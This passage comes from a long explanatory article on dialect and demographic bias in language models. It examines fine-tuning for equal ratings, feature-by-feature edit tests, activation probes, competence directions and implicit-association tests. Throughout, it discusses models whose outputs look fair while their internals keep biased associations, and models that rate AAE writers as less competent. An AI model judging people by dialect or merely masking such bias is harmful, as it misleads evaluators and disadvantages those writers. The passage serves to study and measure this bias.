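| Determination | narrower | – | wider | narrower |
| Calmness | – | narrower | – | wider |
| Politeness | – | narrower | – | wider |
| Sophistication | narrower | narrower | wider | narrower |
| Articulation | – | narrower | wider | wider |
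| Aggression | – | – | wider | narrower |
| Rudeness | – | – | wider | narrower |
| Incoherence | narrower | – | narrower | wider |
| Stupidity | narrower | – | – | wider |
| Unsophistication | narrower | – | narrower | wider |
| Laziness | – | – | narrower | wider |

According to the results section, d fell for half of the traits in isolation. The section lists six that got worse, so the three it doesn't mention presumably improved. The improvements were mainly on undesirable traits according to this passage, but mainly on desirable ones according to the caption of the accompanying chart.

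A mix-up over signs might explain some of this. For an undesirable trait, bias against AAE makes d negative, so an increase from −0.6 to −0.4 means less bias. Reading every increase in d as a wider gap would reverse the results for undesirable traits. The results section doesn't give values of d before and after training for individual traits, so readers can't tell from its text which list is right. The side-by-side list comes from the same analysis and could contain the same kind of error, although no other passage contradicts it.

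The paper's accounts differ on which traits improved both in isolation and side by side. If the results section is right, none did. If the contribution list is right, sophistication did, and if the opening caption is right, both sophistication and determination did. In all three accounts, some gaps narrowed in isolation, but the side-by-side gaps did not reliably narrow too.

The team also tried a simpler remedy, adding two sentences to the original prompt to tell the model that people can express the same meaning in different dialects and that it should not let dialect influence its evaluation. Here too, the paper's accounts of the results differ. According to the results section, the instruction reduces bias side by side and for several traits in isolation, and sometimes works better than fine-tuning. According to the chart captions, the improvements in isolation do not consistently appear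 side by side. Kondapally and colleagues prefer fine-tuning because they consider it more consistent and predictable. However, they report results from only one trained model, and showing that the method is consistent would require several training runs.

### Superficial parity, weak training or noise

A model shows superficial parity only if it reaches parity in the format it was trained on, and this model did not. According to the results section, half of the gaps in isolated ratings widened. The toy correction model, by contrast, scored every pair equally in isolation and still penalized AAE side by side. The real model came closest to this pattern on laziness, unsophistication and incoherence, where the gaps narrowed in isolation and widened in comparison. But the paper's text does not show how far they narrowed, and a partly closed gap could just mean that the training was too weak.

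These results could also be noise. Six improvements out of twelve in isolation and four out of twelve side by side are close to what coin tosses would produce, since twelve tosses give four heads or fewer about 19% of the time. The paper describes the side-by-side changes as generally small. If the team measured the changes on the 173 test pairs alone, a d of 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.16 either way. After training, d can also rise even when the average gap shrinks.

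The training also reduced the model's refusals in isolated ratings, from 42% to 5.46% for AAE and from 39% to 2.85% for Standard American English. If these percentages apply to whole tweets, at most 58% of pairs had scores for both tweets before training, and at least 91% did afterwards. The tweets the model had refused to rate before training may well have larger or smaller dialect gaps than the rest, so some of the change in d could come from including them and not from a change in how the model scores the others.

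Several controls would help to separate these explanations:

- **Repeat the untrained model.** Rating the same pairs twice without any training would show how much d moves by chance. More runs per prompt would help as well. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that two models' choices between good answers departed from their usual verdict 13.6% of the time, and that a stable majority took about 11 runs. Kondapally and colleagues used five, though for scores and not for choices.
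- **Keep the sample fixed.** The comparison should include only pairs that the model rated both before and after training, with each pair shown in both orders.
- **Train a second model without the AAE tweets.** It would learn the answer format and probably refuse less often, but nothing in its training would push the two dialects together. Any further change in the original model would then come from the equal labels.
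- **Train until the isolated gap closes.** On new pairs, it should be no larger than the gap between two Standard American English wordings of the same tweet. If the side-by-side gap closes too, the first attempt was too weak. If it stays open, the parity is superficial.
- **Train on side-by-side ratings as well.** If that gap still does not close, the method may be unable to close it at all, and its persistence after isolated training would say little about hidden bias.

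Nobody appears to have published such a test or repeated the training on a newer or larger model. Neither the experiment nor these controls can show whether the link between dialect and competence weakened inside the model without measuring activations, which the team did not do.

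## Finding the linguistic features that move a rating

In the pair of tweets quoted earlier from Kondapally and colleagues, the AAE version got worse scores for articulation and incoherence, and got 5 for unsophistication against 2 for the Standard American English version. The AAE tweet leaves out "is" before "up stairs", which is a grammatical feature of AAE. It also splits "upstairs" into two words, drops the full stops, has "its" for "it's" and ends in "nite nite", but these are casual typing habits that speakers of any dialect might have.

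Any of these differences could have caused the gap, alone or with others, and the scores for the whole pair can't show which ones did. If the missing "is" caused the gap, the model penalizes AAE grammar. If the missing full stops caused it, the score of a Standard American English tweet typed the same way would drop by the same amount, and some people would think the lower score fair.

### Editing one feature at a time

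A tester can measure how each difference affects the rating by making one change at a time. They delete only "is" from the Standard American English tweet and have the model rate the result, then put "is" back and change only the spelling. They also test the changes in combination, because two features together may lower the rating by more than the sum of their separate effects. Statisticians call a test of every combination a factorial test. The five differences in the tweet, each present or absent, give $2^5$, or 32, versions.

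Two features are enough to show the arithmetic. The articulation ratings below are invented, and each stands for an average over many tweets and runs.

| | Usual spelling | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| "is" present | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| "is" deleted | 3.7 | 2.5 |

Deleting "is", which linguists call copula deletion, lowers the rating by 0.3 points in a text with the usual spelling and by 0.9 points in a respelled one. The main effect of copula deletion is the average of the two, 0.6 points. Respelling lowers the rating by 0.6 points when "is" is kept and by 1.2 points when it is deleted, so its main effect is 0.9 points. The two edits also have an interaction of 0.6 points, because together they lower the rating by 1.5 points, while their separate effects add up to 0.9.

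A regression gives the same information:

$$\text{rating} = \beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_R R + \beta_{CR}\, C R + \varepsilon$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the tester deleted "is", $R$ is 1 if they respelled the text, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. The invented ratings give $\beta_0 = 4.0$, $\beta_C = -0.3$, $\beta_R = -0.6$ and $\beta_{CR} = -0.6$.

Testing only single edits would give different answers depending on the starting text. In the Standard American English version, dropping "is" lowers the rating by 0.3 points and changing the spelling lowers it by 0.6, which leaves 0.6 points of the full gap unexplained. In the AAE version, restoring "is" raises the rating by 0.9 points and restoring the spelling raises it by 1.2, for a total larger than the full gap.

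The table also shows how score parity can hide a penalty. Matched pairs contain only the top-left and bottom-right versions. Suppose training raises the bottom-right rating to 4.0 and changes nothing else. The pair now has equal scores, but a writer who omits "is" and spells conventionally still gets 3.7. In the regression, parity requires only that $\beta_C + \beta_R + \beta_{CR} = 0$, so each of the three coefficients can be far from zero. AAE speakers who apply for jobs may well check their spelling, so the versions that matched pairs leave out matter in practice.

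Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many ratings. With $n$ independent ratings in each cell and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for a main effect and $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. The limits of the rating scale can also create an interaction by themselves. If one edit has already lowered a text's rating to 1, a second edit can't lower it further and will look harmless.

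### Eight features of AAE

Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of AAE one at a time, mostly in texts of two or three words. For each feature, they measured stereotype strength using the stereotypes from 1933. A score of zero means that a model associated these stereotypes no more closely with the AAE version than with the standard version.

| Feature | Example | Average | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | T5 |
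|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | she be drinking | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.183 | 0.110 |
| *Finna* for the near future | she finna help | 0.070 | 0.037 | 0.230 | 0.023 |
| *Been* for "has been" | she been pulling | 0.062 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Missing "is" or "are" | she parking | 0.058 | 0.035 | 0.097 | 0.061 |
| *Ain't* | she ain't walking | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.022 |
| *-in* for "-ing" | chattin | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
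| *Stay* for a frequent habit | she stay writing | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.121 | 0.043 |
| Missing *-s* on a verb | she sing | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.015 |

All eight features had average effects significantly above zero, so a single feature can be enough to evoke the stereotypes. Habitual *be* had more than eight times the effect of a missing *-s*. But a ranking from one model may not hold for another, since *finna* had the strongest effect in RoBERTa and no significant effect in T5.

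Some of the edits changed more than one feature. The standard version of "she be drinking" was "she's usually drinking", so the word "usually" could account for part of the largest effect in the table. "She parking" and "she's parking" are a better comparison because they differ only in the contracted "is".

The researchers also tested an error that is not part of AAE, "he am going". Its stereotype strength was −0.005, so bad grammar alone did not evoke the stereotypes. *Fixin to*, a Southern form related to *finna*, scored 0.033, about half the score of *finna*.

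Random errors had a larger effect. When the researchers gave each word in the Standard American English tweets a 25% chance of a random change, stereotype strength was 0.048, compared with 0.097 for the real AAE tweets. The altered tweets were much harder for the models to predict but evoked weaker stereotypes, which supports the study's conclusion that errors alone cannot explain the pattern. Still, they produced about half the effect of the real AAE tweets, which is a lot for a control. The researchers suggest that random changes sometimes reproduce AAE features, such as a missing "is". Spelling and punctuation may still account for some of the "nite nite" tweet's negative effect.

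To test features in combination, the researchers used software that inserts AAE grammar into standard sentences by rule. Stereotype strength was 0.029 for sentences with one feature and 0.069 for sentences with at least three. The two sets contained different sentences, so this comparison cannot show whether any two features interact. The single-feature tests measured associations with adjectives, not scores from 1 to 5.

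### Sentences that people wrote

Dialect text that software generates by rule can sound unnatural and may understate how much dialect affects a model. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites an earlier study in which AAE features inserted by rule lowered models' scores on reasoning problems considerably less than AAE rewrites by people did.

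*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, from July 2026, starts from real tweets instead. Its corpus, REAL-AAE, contains 17,479 triplets, each made up of an AAE tweet, a Gemini model's translation into Standard American English, and the same model's translation back into AAE. Three native speakers judged whether the meaning had survived in 2,000 of the triplets. All three agreed, whether the answer was yes or no, in 91.3% of cases, so this figure doesn't measure how many translations were good.

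The translation back into AAE helps to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of a sloppy translation. If a model labels the sentiment of the two AAE versions differently, rewording alone was enough to change its answer. The study's consistency measure, conditional Dialect Group Invariance, therefore leaves such cases out:

$$\text{cDGI} = \Pr\left(y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{standard}} \mid y^{\text{AAE}} = y^{\text{back}}\right)$$

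Each $y$ is the model's label (positive, negative or neutral) for one version of the tweet. The measure also uses only triplets whose back-translation the native speakers found natural. A score of 1 would mean that dialect never changed the label. Of the six models, Gemma-3 scored highest, at 0.866, and Llama-3.1-70B scored lowest, at 0.525.

The low scores may not be entirely due to dialect bias, since a model that picked one of the three labels at random would have no such bias and still score only about 0.33. Llama-3.1-70B gave all three versions of a tweet the same label only 28% of the time, and some of that inconsistency is probably instability unrelated to dialect. Researchers could measure how much by testing a second translation into Standard American English.

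To look for the features responsible, the researchers cut each tweet into a beginning and an ending and compared the probabilities of the two endings:

$$\text{LP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c}\log\frac{P(\text{standard ending}_i \mid c)}{P(\text{AAE ending}_i \mid c)}$$

Here $c$ runs over the two versions of the beginning, and a positive LP means a preference for Standard American English. The six models' average LPs ranged from 34.9 to 89.3. The researchers then sorted the tweets by four kinds of feature: auxiliaries ("we was"), markers of habit or completion ("he be working"), words before the verb ("she done finished"), and clause-level constructions, mainly negative concord ("ain't nobody"). In every model, LP was positive for all four kinds and highest for the clause-level constructions.

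This is weaker evidence than we would get from changing only the negation in each tweet, because tweets with negative concord may differ from the rest in other ways. Perhaps people use it more when they are angry, or together with other AAE features. Length matters too, because the log-probability of an ending is a sum over its tokens. If tweets with negative concord tend to have longer endings, or endings with more unusual spellings, they will have a higher LP for that reason alone.

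Habitual *be*, the strongest feature in Hofmann and colleagues' test, belongs to a group with one of the smaller effects here. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can assign a low probability to a construction without associating the person who uses it with laziness or stupidity. LP is therefore a poor guide to which features lower a rating.

### Separating sound from grammar

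Research on speech recognition, software that turns speech into text, offers a good model for testing features together. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied a pronunciation feature, consonant cluster reduction (as when "test" becomes "tes'"), and a grammatical feature, the omission of "is" or "are". They ran five recognition systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 AAE speakers. They estimated the effect of each feature in utterances where the other could not occur, then fit a regression like the one above to utterances where both could occur, with and without the interaction.

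Utterances with a missing "is" or "are" had a word error rate 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher. This rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. Some of the increase may come from systems putting the "is" back, which adds 10 points to the error rate of a ten-word utterance. Cluster reduction made the affected word harder to transcribe, but it raised the error rate of the whole utterance by at most 3.2 points. For four of the five systems, that increase disappeared when the researchers counted each utterance once instead of once for every cluster it contained. Testers who rate text could make the same mistake by treating a tweet with three respellings as three observations.

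Adding an interaction term did not improve the regression for any system, so the two effects seem to add up without making each other worse. But the estimates were imprecise enough that the combined effect could be about four points larger than the sum of the separate effects, or about eight points smaller.

Mojarad and Tang worked with natural speech, so the utterances with a missing "is" may have differed from the others in length or other ways. They also used software to decide whether a speaker had reduced a consonant cluster. The software agreed with one human annotator on 64.0% of the words and with another on 41.1%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 60.3%. Errors in these labels can hide a real effect. Someone who edits written text avoids both problems because they know exactly what they changed.

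### Hedged answers in job interviews

Features that mark a style rather than a dialect can also lower a score. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) prepared two answers to each of 100 interview questions, one confident and one hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". Seven models rated the answers from 1 to 5. Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, so the hedged scores were about 20% lower. The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly the same gap as a share of the lower score. The gap ranged from 0.41 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.30 for Llama-3.3-70B.

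The researchers checked by hand that both answers had the same content, but their sample pairs still differ. When asked about juggling several projects, both applicants say they prioritize by urgency and impact, but only the confident one mentions task management tools. Good examples earn a higher score under the scoring instructions, so part of the gap may be deserved. A hedge can also change what an applicant claims. "I'm fairly comfortable using Python" is a weaker claim than "I know how to use Python". Adding only "I think" to the confident answer would better isolate the effect of the hedge.

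In a second test, the answers lacked words such as "the" and "a", which speakers of languages without articles often drop in English. Four of the seven models scored these answers significantly differently from the originals. Kharchenko and colleagues take the non-significant results for the other three as a sign that their method can detect the absence of bias, but the test may just have been too small to detect a difference.

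They also tried to close the hedging gap. Prompting with instructions, worked examples and written reasoning reduced it by 22.5%, and fine-tuning reduced it more. Three terms in the training loss penalized differences between the two answers, using the squared gap in expected scores, a divergence between digit probabilities and the difference in final-layer activations. A fourth penalized high scores for either answer. No term rewarded accurate scores, so the loss is lowest for a model that gives every answer a 1, a harsher version of the constant model in the earlier toy example. Training may have stopped long before that point, but we couldn't tell from the smaller gap alone.

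### From a feature to a gap between groups

A feature that lowers ratings creates a gap between two groups only if one group uses it more. Kharchenko and colleagues present hedging as a marker of gender and cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. At those rates, a penalty on hedging would lower women's ratings only slightly more than men's.

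With AAE, a common feature with a modest effect can matter more than a rare one with a large effect. De Timmerman and colleagues had a linguist mark five features in 500 conversational turns from interviews with AAE speakers. A missing form of "be" occurred in 32 turns and habitual *be* in 14. Multiplying these counts by Hofmann and colleagues' stereotype strengths gives about 1.9 for the missing "be" (32 × 0.058) and 1.6 for habitual *be* (14 × 0.111). The missing "be" comes out slightly ahead, even though its effect per use is about half as large. The calculation is rough because it combines two kinds of text and ignores interactions.

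Counting features in a large corpus requires automatic detection, and language models vary in how well they do it. De Timmerman and colleagues tested models on 100 five-turn excerpts, asking whether each feature was present. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.91 when it could reason before answering. Without reasoning, it scored 0.62 to 0.69 depending on the prompt, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.62 to 0.65. These are small models from 2025, so better ones may do well without reasoning first. One linguist provided the answers used for scoring, and no AAE speaker checked them.

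Most of the mistakes were false alarms. When the two models without reasoning searched for a missing *-s* using the researchers' own prompt, fewer than a quarter of the excerpts they flagged contained one. False alarms make a feature's effect look smaller than it is. If a detector finds every real case but only half of its hits are real, comparing flagged with unflagged sentences will show roughly half of the true difference.

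### Token attribution

Token attribution may be a quicker way to find these features. It estimates how much each token in a text contributed to a single rating. Some methods delete or mask one token at a time and record how the score changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector.

These methods are a poor fit for AAE because a missing "is" has no token, so they have to assign its effect to neighbouring words such as "he" and "up", or to nothing. De Timmerman and colleagues saw a related problem. When models correctly detected a feature and quoted the words that showed it, they located multiple negation almost perfectly but were less accurate with missing words.

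Deleting a token can also introduce a new error into the text, and the rating may change because of that error rather than the loss of the word. The result depends on the comparison text, as it did for single edits in the invented table. Gradients can make a token that settled the rating appear to have almost no influence, because the gradient of a digit's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Attribution is most useful for suggesting which edits to try.

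### Closed models and internal causes

Anyone who can use a closed model can run a factorial test on it, because testing edits requires only a prompt and a score, not the access to the model's weights that gradients require. With 200 tweets, 32 versions of each and five runs per version, the test takes 32,000 ratings, which an automated system can manage. A tester with more than five or six features can test a subset of the combinations, but won't be able to estimate every interaction.

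A test like this can show that deleting "is" lowers the rating, but not why. The model might recognize AAE and associate its speakers with low competence, or it might treat the missing word as a typing error without linking it to any group of people. The "he am going" result is evidence against the typing-error explanation for the adjectives that three old models chose, but that explanation could still apply to a current model's articulation score.

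The problem is harder after a developer has trained a model for equal scores. If no single feature or combination changes the isolated ratings any more, the training may have removed the bias, as in the removal model from the earlier toy example, or it may have added a correction that exactly cancels each feature's penalty. A cruder correction would be easier to notice. Suppose the model adds 0.8 points whenever it detects AAE. A text whose only AAE feature is *finna*, with a penalty of 0.2 points, will then score 0.6 points higher than its standard version, while a text whose single feature is too faint for the model to detect will still lose points. Uneven results like these would suggest that the model is correcting for a bias it still has. But training that removed the bias for only some features could also leave some texts with a penalty, and the ratings alone might not distinguish this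 partial removal from a correction.

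## What a model can still represent when its scores are equal

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its activations while it rates a text. In the earlier toy model, they could read the internal judgement $h$ directly instead of guessing it from the scores. Real models have no single number labelled as the judgement, so researchers have to find which combination, if any, of the thousands of numbers in an activation varies with dialect or competence.

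### Two ways to read an activation

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activation. To build one for dialect, researchers run many labelled texts through the model and record the activation $h$ at one layer and token position. They leave the model itself unchanged. Then they fit a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{AAE} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

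is high for AAE texts and low for Standard American English texts. If the probe beats chance on new texts, the activations contain information about dialect. The model may still make no use of that information when it produces a score, because the probe is a separate program and can pick up a pattern that nothing later in the model depends on.

The difference-in-means method needs no fitting. Researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in some property, such as whether the writer sounds like an expert or a novice. They average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other:

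$$e = \bar{h}_{\text{expert}} - \bar{h}_{\text{novice}}$$

This vector is a *direction* for competence. To measure how far a new activation lies along it, they compute the projection

$$E = \frac{h \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 5) for experts and (1, 1) for novices. Then $e$ is (3, 4), with length 5. If the Standard American English text in a matched pair has the activation (2, 3), its projection is (6 + 12)/5, or 3.6. If the AAE text has the activation (3, 1), its projection is (9 + 4)/5, or 2.6. The gap of 1.0 is a fifth of the distance between the average expert and the average novice.

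A dialect probe tests whether the model represents that a text is in African American English (AAE), which even an unbiased model has to do. Projecting the model's activations onto a competence direction is a closer measure of underlying bias, since it tests whether the model's estimate of the writer's competence changes with the dialect.

### Group information that survives debiasing

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to predict the sentiment of tweets while trying to keep the writer's race out of its internal vectors. They used dialect as a proxy for race, with African American English (AAE) standing for Black writers and Standard American English for White ones. They trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the dialect label from the vectors, and trained the first network to make those predictions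 fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than guessing.

The researchers then froze the vectors and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary. Its accuracy was 56.0%, or 59.7% on tweets left out of the adversarial training. The figure was 64.5% without any adversary, so the training had removed more than half of the recoverable information but not all of it. A good result on a measure is weak evidence once training has targeted that measure, and this applies to equal scores too. Elazar and Goldberg inferred that text classifiers probably base decisions on such attributes. Their experiments showed that the information was present but did not test whether the sentiment predictions used it.

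Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, studied word embeddings, the fixed vectors that older language software assigned to words. Earlier researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", then removed that component from words with no explicit gender. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that had been most biased and used an algorithm to sort their altered vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original gender association of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A classifier trained on some of the biased words predicted the original association of others with 88.88% accuracy.

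After the removal, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. Similarly, a zero projection on one competence direction would not prove that a model had stopped linking dialect with competence. However, some of what the classifier recovered was meaning rather than stereotype. The most female-associated words included "breastfeeding", which any accurate embedding has to place near other words about mothers.

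### Better outputs over an unchanged interior

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) compares bias in a model's outputs with the gender information in its activations. The researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model was right about women than about men, then correlated this gap with the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means the model tends to be more accurate for women, relative to men, in occupations with a larger share of women.

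The correlation was 0.76 after ordinary training and 0.32 after training on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Gender remained almost as easy to extract from the activations, with a compression score of 3.57 compared with 4.12. Compression is higher when a probe can more easily learn to predict gender from the activations. The researchers then froze the debiased language model and retrained only the final classification layer on the original, unbalanced data. The correlation rose to 0.70, close to the 0.78 of a model trained without debiasing.

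Another version left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the final layer on balanced data, which reduced the correlation to 0.15. RoBERTa's activations could not have changed, so the improvement came entirely from the final layer. A model trained for equal rating scores could in principle improve in the same way.

Retraining on unbalanced data taught the final layer to use gender again, so the bias that came back was partly new. The test showed that the activations still held the information a biased classifier needs, but not that the debiased model had been treating women worse. The compression scores have a more basic limit, because how easily a probe can extract gender is a poor measure of prejudice. A RoBERTa with random weights, which had learned nothing about men, women or jobs, scored 5.61, higher than the ordinary trained model. The probe could presumably read gender from traces of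 words like "she" and "he" in the input.

The same study also contains evidence that debiasing can change more than a model's final layers. In a task about which person a pronoun refers to, the researchers added copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped, which resembles training on matched pairs. The gap in F1 between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences fell from 6.63 points to 2.30, and compression fell from 1.98 to 1.50. After they retrained the final layers, the gap was 3.67 points, compared with 6.07 for a model trained without swapped copies. More than half of the improvement remained, so it did not depend only on the final layers.

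### A direction for competence

These studies looked for gender or dialect in the activations, but Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for a representation of how competent the person seems. They wrote expert sentences, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and novice sentences, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They took the difference between the average activations for the two sets as a competence direction in each of three open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

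For the main experiment, GPT-5 wrote 100 work questions for each of 20 professions. Every prompt ended with a remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and some also gave the user's profession. The researchers projected the activation at the end of the remark onto the competence direction. They also measured the reading level of the answers with two standard formulas based on word length, sentence length and the share of unfamiliar words. With five answers per question, each group of users received 10,000 answers.

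The researchers first checked that the direction was related to competence. Adding a multiple of it to the activations, a method called steering, raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting it lowered the level. For nearly every profession, users who named a relevant profession had higher projections onto the direction than users from unrelated fields. Adults also had higher projections than children.

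Projections also differed between other groups. In Gemma-2-2B, they were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma-2-9B, they were high for Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and much lower for White men than for other groups. These differences do not follow the usual stereotypes. The reading level of the answers varied little with race or gender, although low-income users tended to get simpler answers. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the associations inside these models.

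The paper is inconsistent about the size of these differences. The caption of the chart showing both measures says that gender and race made no significant difference, but the text treats the racial differences in competence scores as evidence of hidden bias. The caption may be referring only to reading levels, but it doesn't say so. According to the text, naming a profession also reduced the disparities, but according to the caption, the opposite was common in Gemma-2-9B.

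Prompts that mention only a demographic group also pose a problem. Fuentes and Mueller call income, race and gender irrelevant because they should not change a rational estimate of expertise when profession and education stay the same. A prompt that states only the user's income holds neither constant. People with high incomes have more schooling on average, so a higher projection might reflect a guess about education. That guess can still be unfair to an individual, but prompts that also state the profession are a better test.

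### Equal hiring rates

The second experiment used 111 résumés for an IT job. Each appeared under four names, suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man, and the model answered yes or no to hiring the candidate. Steering along the competence direction changed the share of candidates hired:

| Model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
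| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Without steering, hiring rates for the four groups were within 3.6 percentage points of each other in every model, and no difference was significant. The test was not very sensitive, since each group's rate in Gemma-2-2B had a margin of error of about nine points. Comparing decisions on each résumé under its four names would have been more precise.

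In the main text, Fuentes and Mueller write that the internal signals behind hiring differed between groups even though hiring rates did not. Their appendix contradicts this, reporting no significant group differences in the internal scores on the résumé task. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, average competence scores ranged from 34.91 for White women to 35.07 for White men. That gap of 0.16 might matter if it were real, since hired and rejected candidates differed by only 0.23, but the study does not show that it is. The evidence for internal differences therefore comes from the question task, while the evidence for equal hiring comes from the résumé task, and neither task clearly shows both.

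In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates scored slightly higher along the competence direction than hired ones (0.17 compared with 0.16), yet steering down along that direction cut the hiring rate by more than half. A model can evidently respond to a strong artificial push along a direction that does not explain its ordinary decisions. In the question task, the researchers pushed by at least five times the difference between experts and novices, and changing a name is unlikely to have such a large effect.

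Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on traits such as adaptability and teamwork. Most of the directions they built for those traits were similar to the competence direction, so "competence" may be too narrow a label for what they found. They also built a hiring direction from résumés that did or did not suit the job. Steering down along it cut Llama's hiring rate to 2.7%. But they had chosen its layer and position for their effect on the yes-or-no answer, partly using the same résumés, so a large effect is less surprising.

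The study did not test dialect or train any model for equal scores. Its closest evidence on training comes from comparing the models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a text predictor to follow requests. After tuning, competence scores were generally higher, but the groups ranked in much the same order.

### Associations that direct questions miss

A tester can also look for hidden associations without access to a model's activations. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words quickly and tend to be faster when the pairings fit a stereotype. A language model's reaction time means little, so the researchers gave the model a list of words and told it to write one of two group words after each.

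GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on standard tests. On questions without enough information to answer, it correctly declined to pick a group 98% of the time. But when it had to write "black" or "white" after sixteen words, it put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones. The score for such a list is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{n_{aA}}{n_{aA} + n_{aB}} + \frac{n_{bB}}{n_{bA} + n_{bB}} - 1$$

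where $n_{aA}$ is how many words stereotypically linked to group $a$ the model paired with that group, and $n_{aB}$ is how many words linked to group $b$ it paired with group $a$. The other two counts work the same way for group $b$. A score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, and 0 means no preference. GPT-4's answers about race scored 1. On a list of school subjects, it gave five of seven sciences to "boy" and five of seven humanities to "girl", which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. Across eight models, the average showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

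The researchers then asked the models to make related decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive job. When it did the word test and a decision task in one prompt, each extra unit of word bias multiplied the odds of a biased decision by about 2.7. However, its word pairings may have influenced the decision that followed, and the decision tasks asked it to split two roles between two people. Both tests measure only outputs, so they cannot show where in the model the bias comes from.

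Later work has repeated the word test with newer models and other groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked openly, but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether written reasoning before the answer reduces the bias. Across fifteen stereotypes, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's scores also fell, from 0.413 for GPT-4.1 to 0.130 for o3, but these are different models. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed.

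The result for Claude is especially relevant to superficial parity because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, so its weights were identical in both conditions. Whatever produced the biased pairings without reasoning was still in the weights when the model reasoned and gave fairer answers. The fairer answers depended on a setting that a customer could turn off to save money. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models may do better on this particular test and still show bias elsewhere.

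### When a model stops representing race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a case where less information about race in a model's activations went with more biased answers. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes it a safe assistant. When prompts asked openly whether "black" goes with words such as "revolver", biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.13% after the training. But when prompts asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with such words, stereotypical pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

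To find out why, the researchers turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts into a new prompt that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. They then measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

$$r = \Delta P(\text{colour}) - \Delta P(\text{race})$$

The score was 0.188 for the assistant and −0.022 for the original model, so safety training had moved the two words towards colour. For names that suggest race, the assistant's score was −0.345, which shows that it could still represent race. Sun and colleagues propose that the model's learned safeguards work only when it represents the topic as race. When they made the 8B model represent race more strongly, stereotypical pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2% if they edited its activations and to 42.4% if they fine-tuned it.

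A less worrying interpretation is that the model takes "black" to mean a colour. Pairing it with unpleasant words may then reflect how English uses dark and light, and have little to do with Black people. In the 70B assistant, racial names produced stereotypical pairings only 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, so by their standard the pairings are a problem either way. But the pairings are weak evidence of a hidden judgement about people. The activations they examined also came from the 8B model, which agreed with the biased statements 61.1% of the time when asked openly, and not from the model that looked unbiased.

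### Whether a hidden association is a bias

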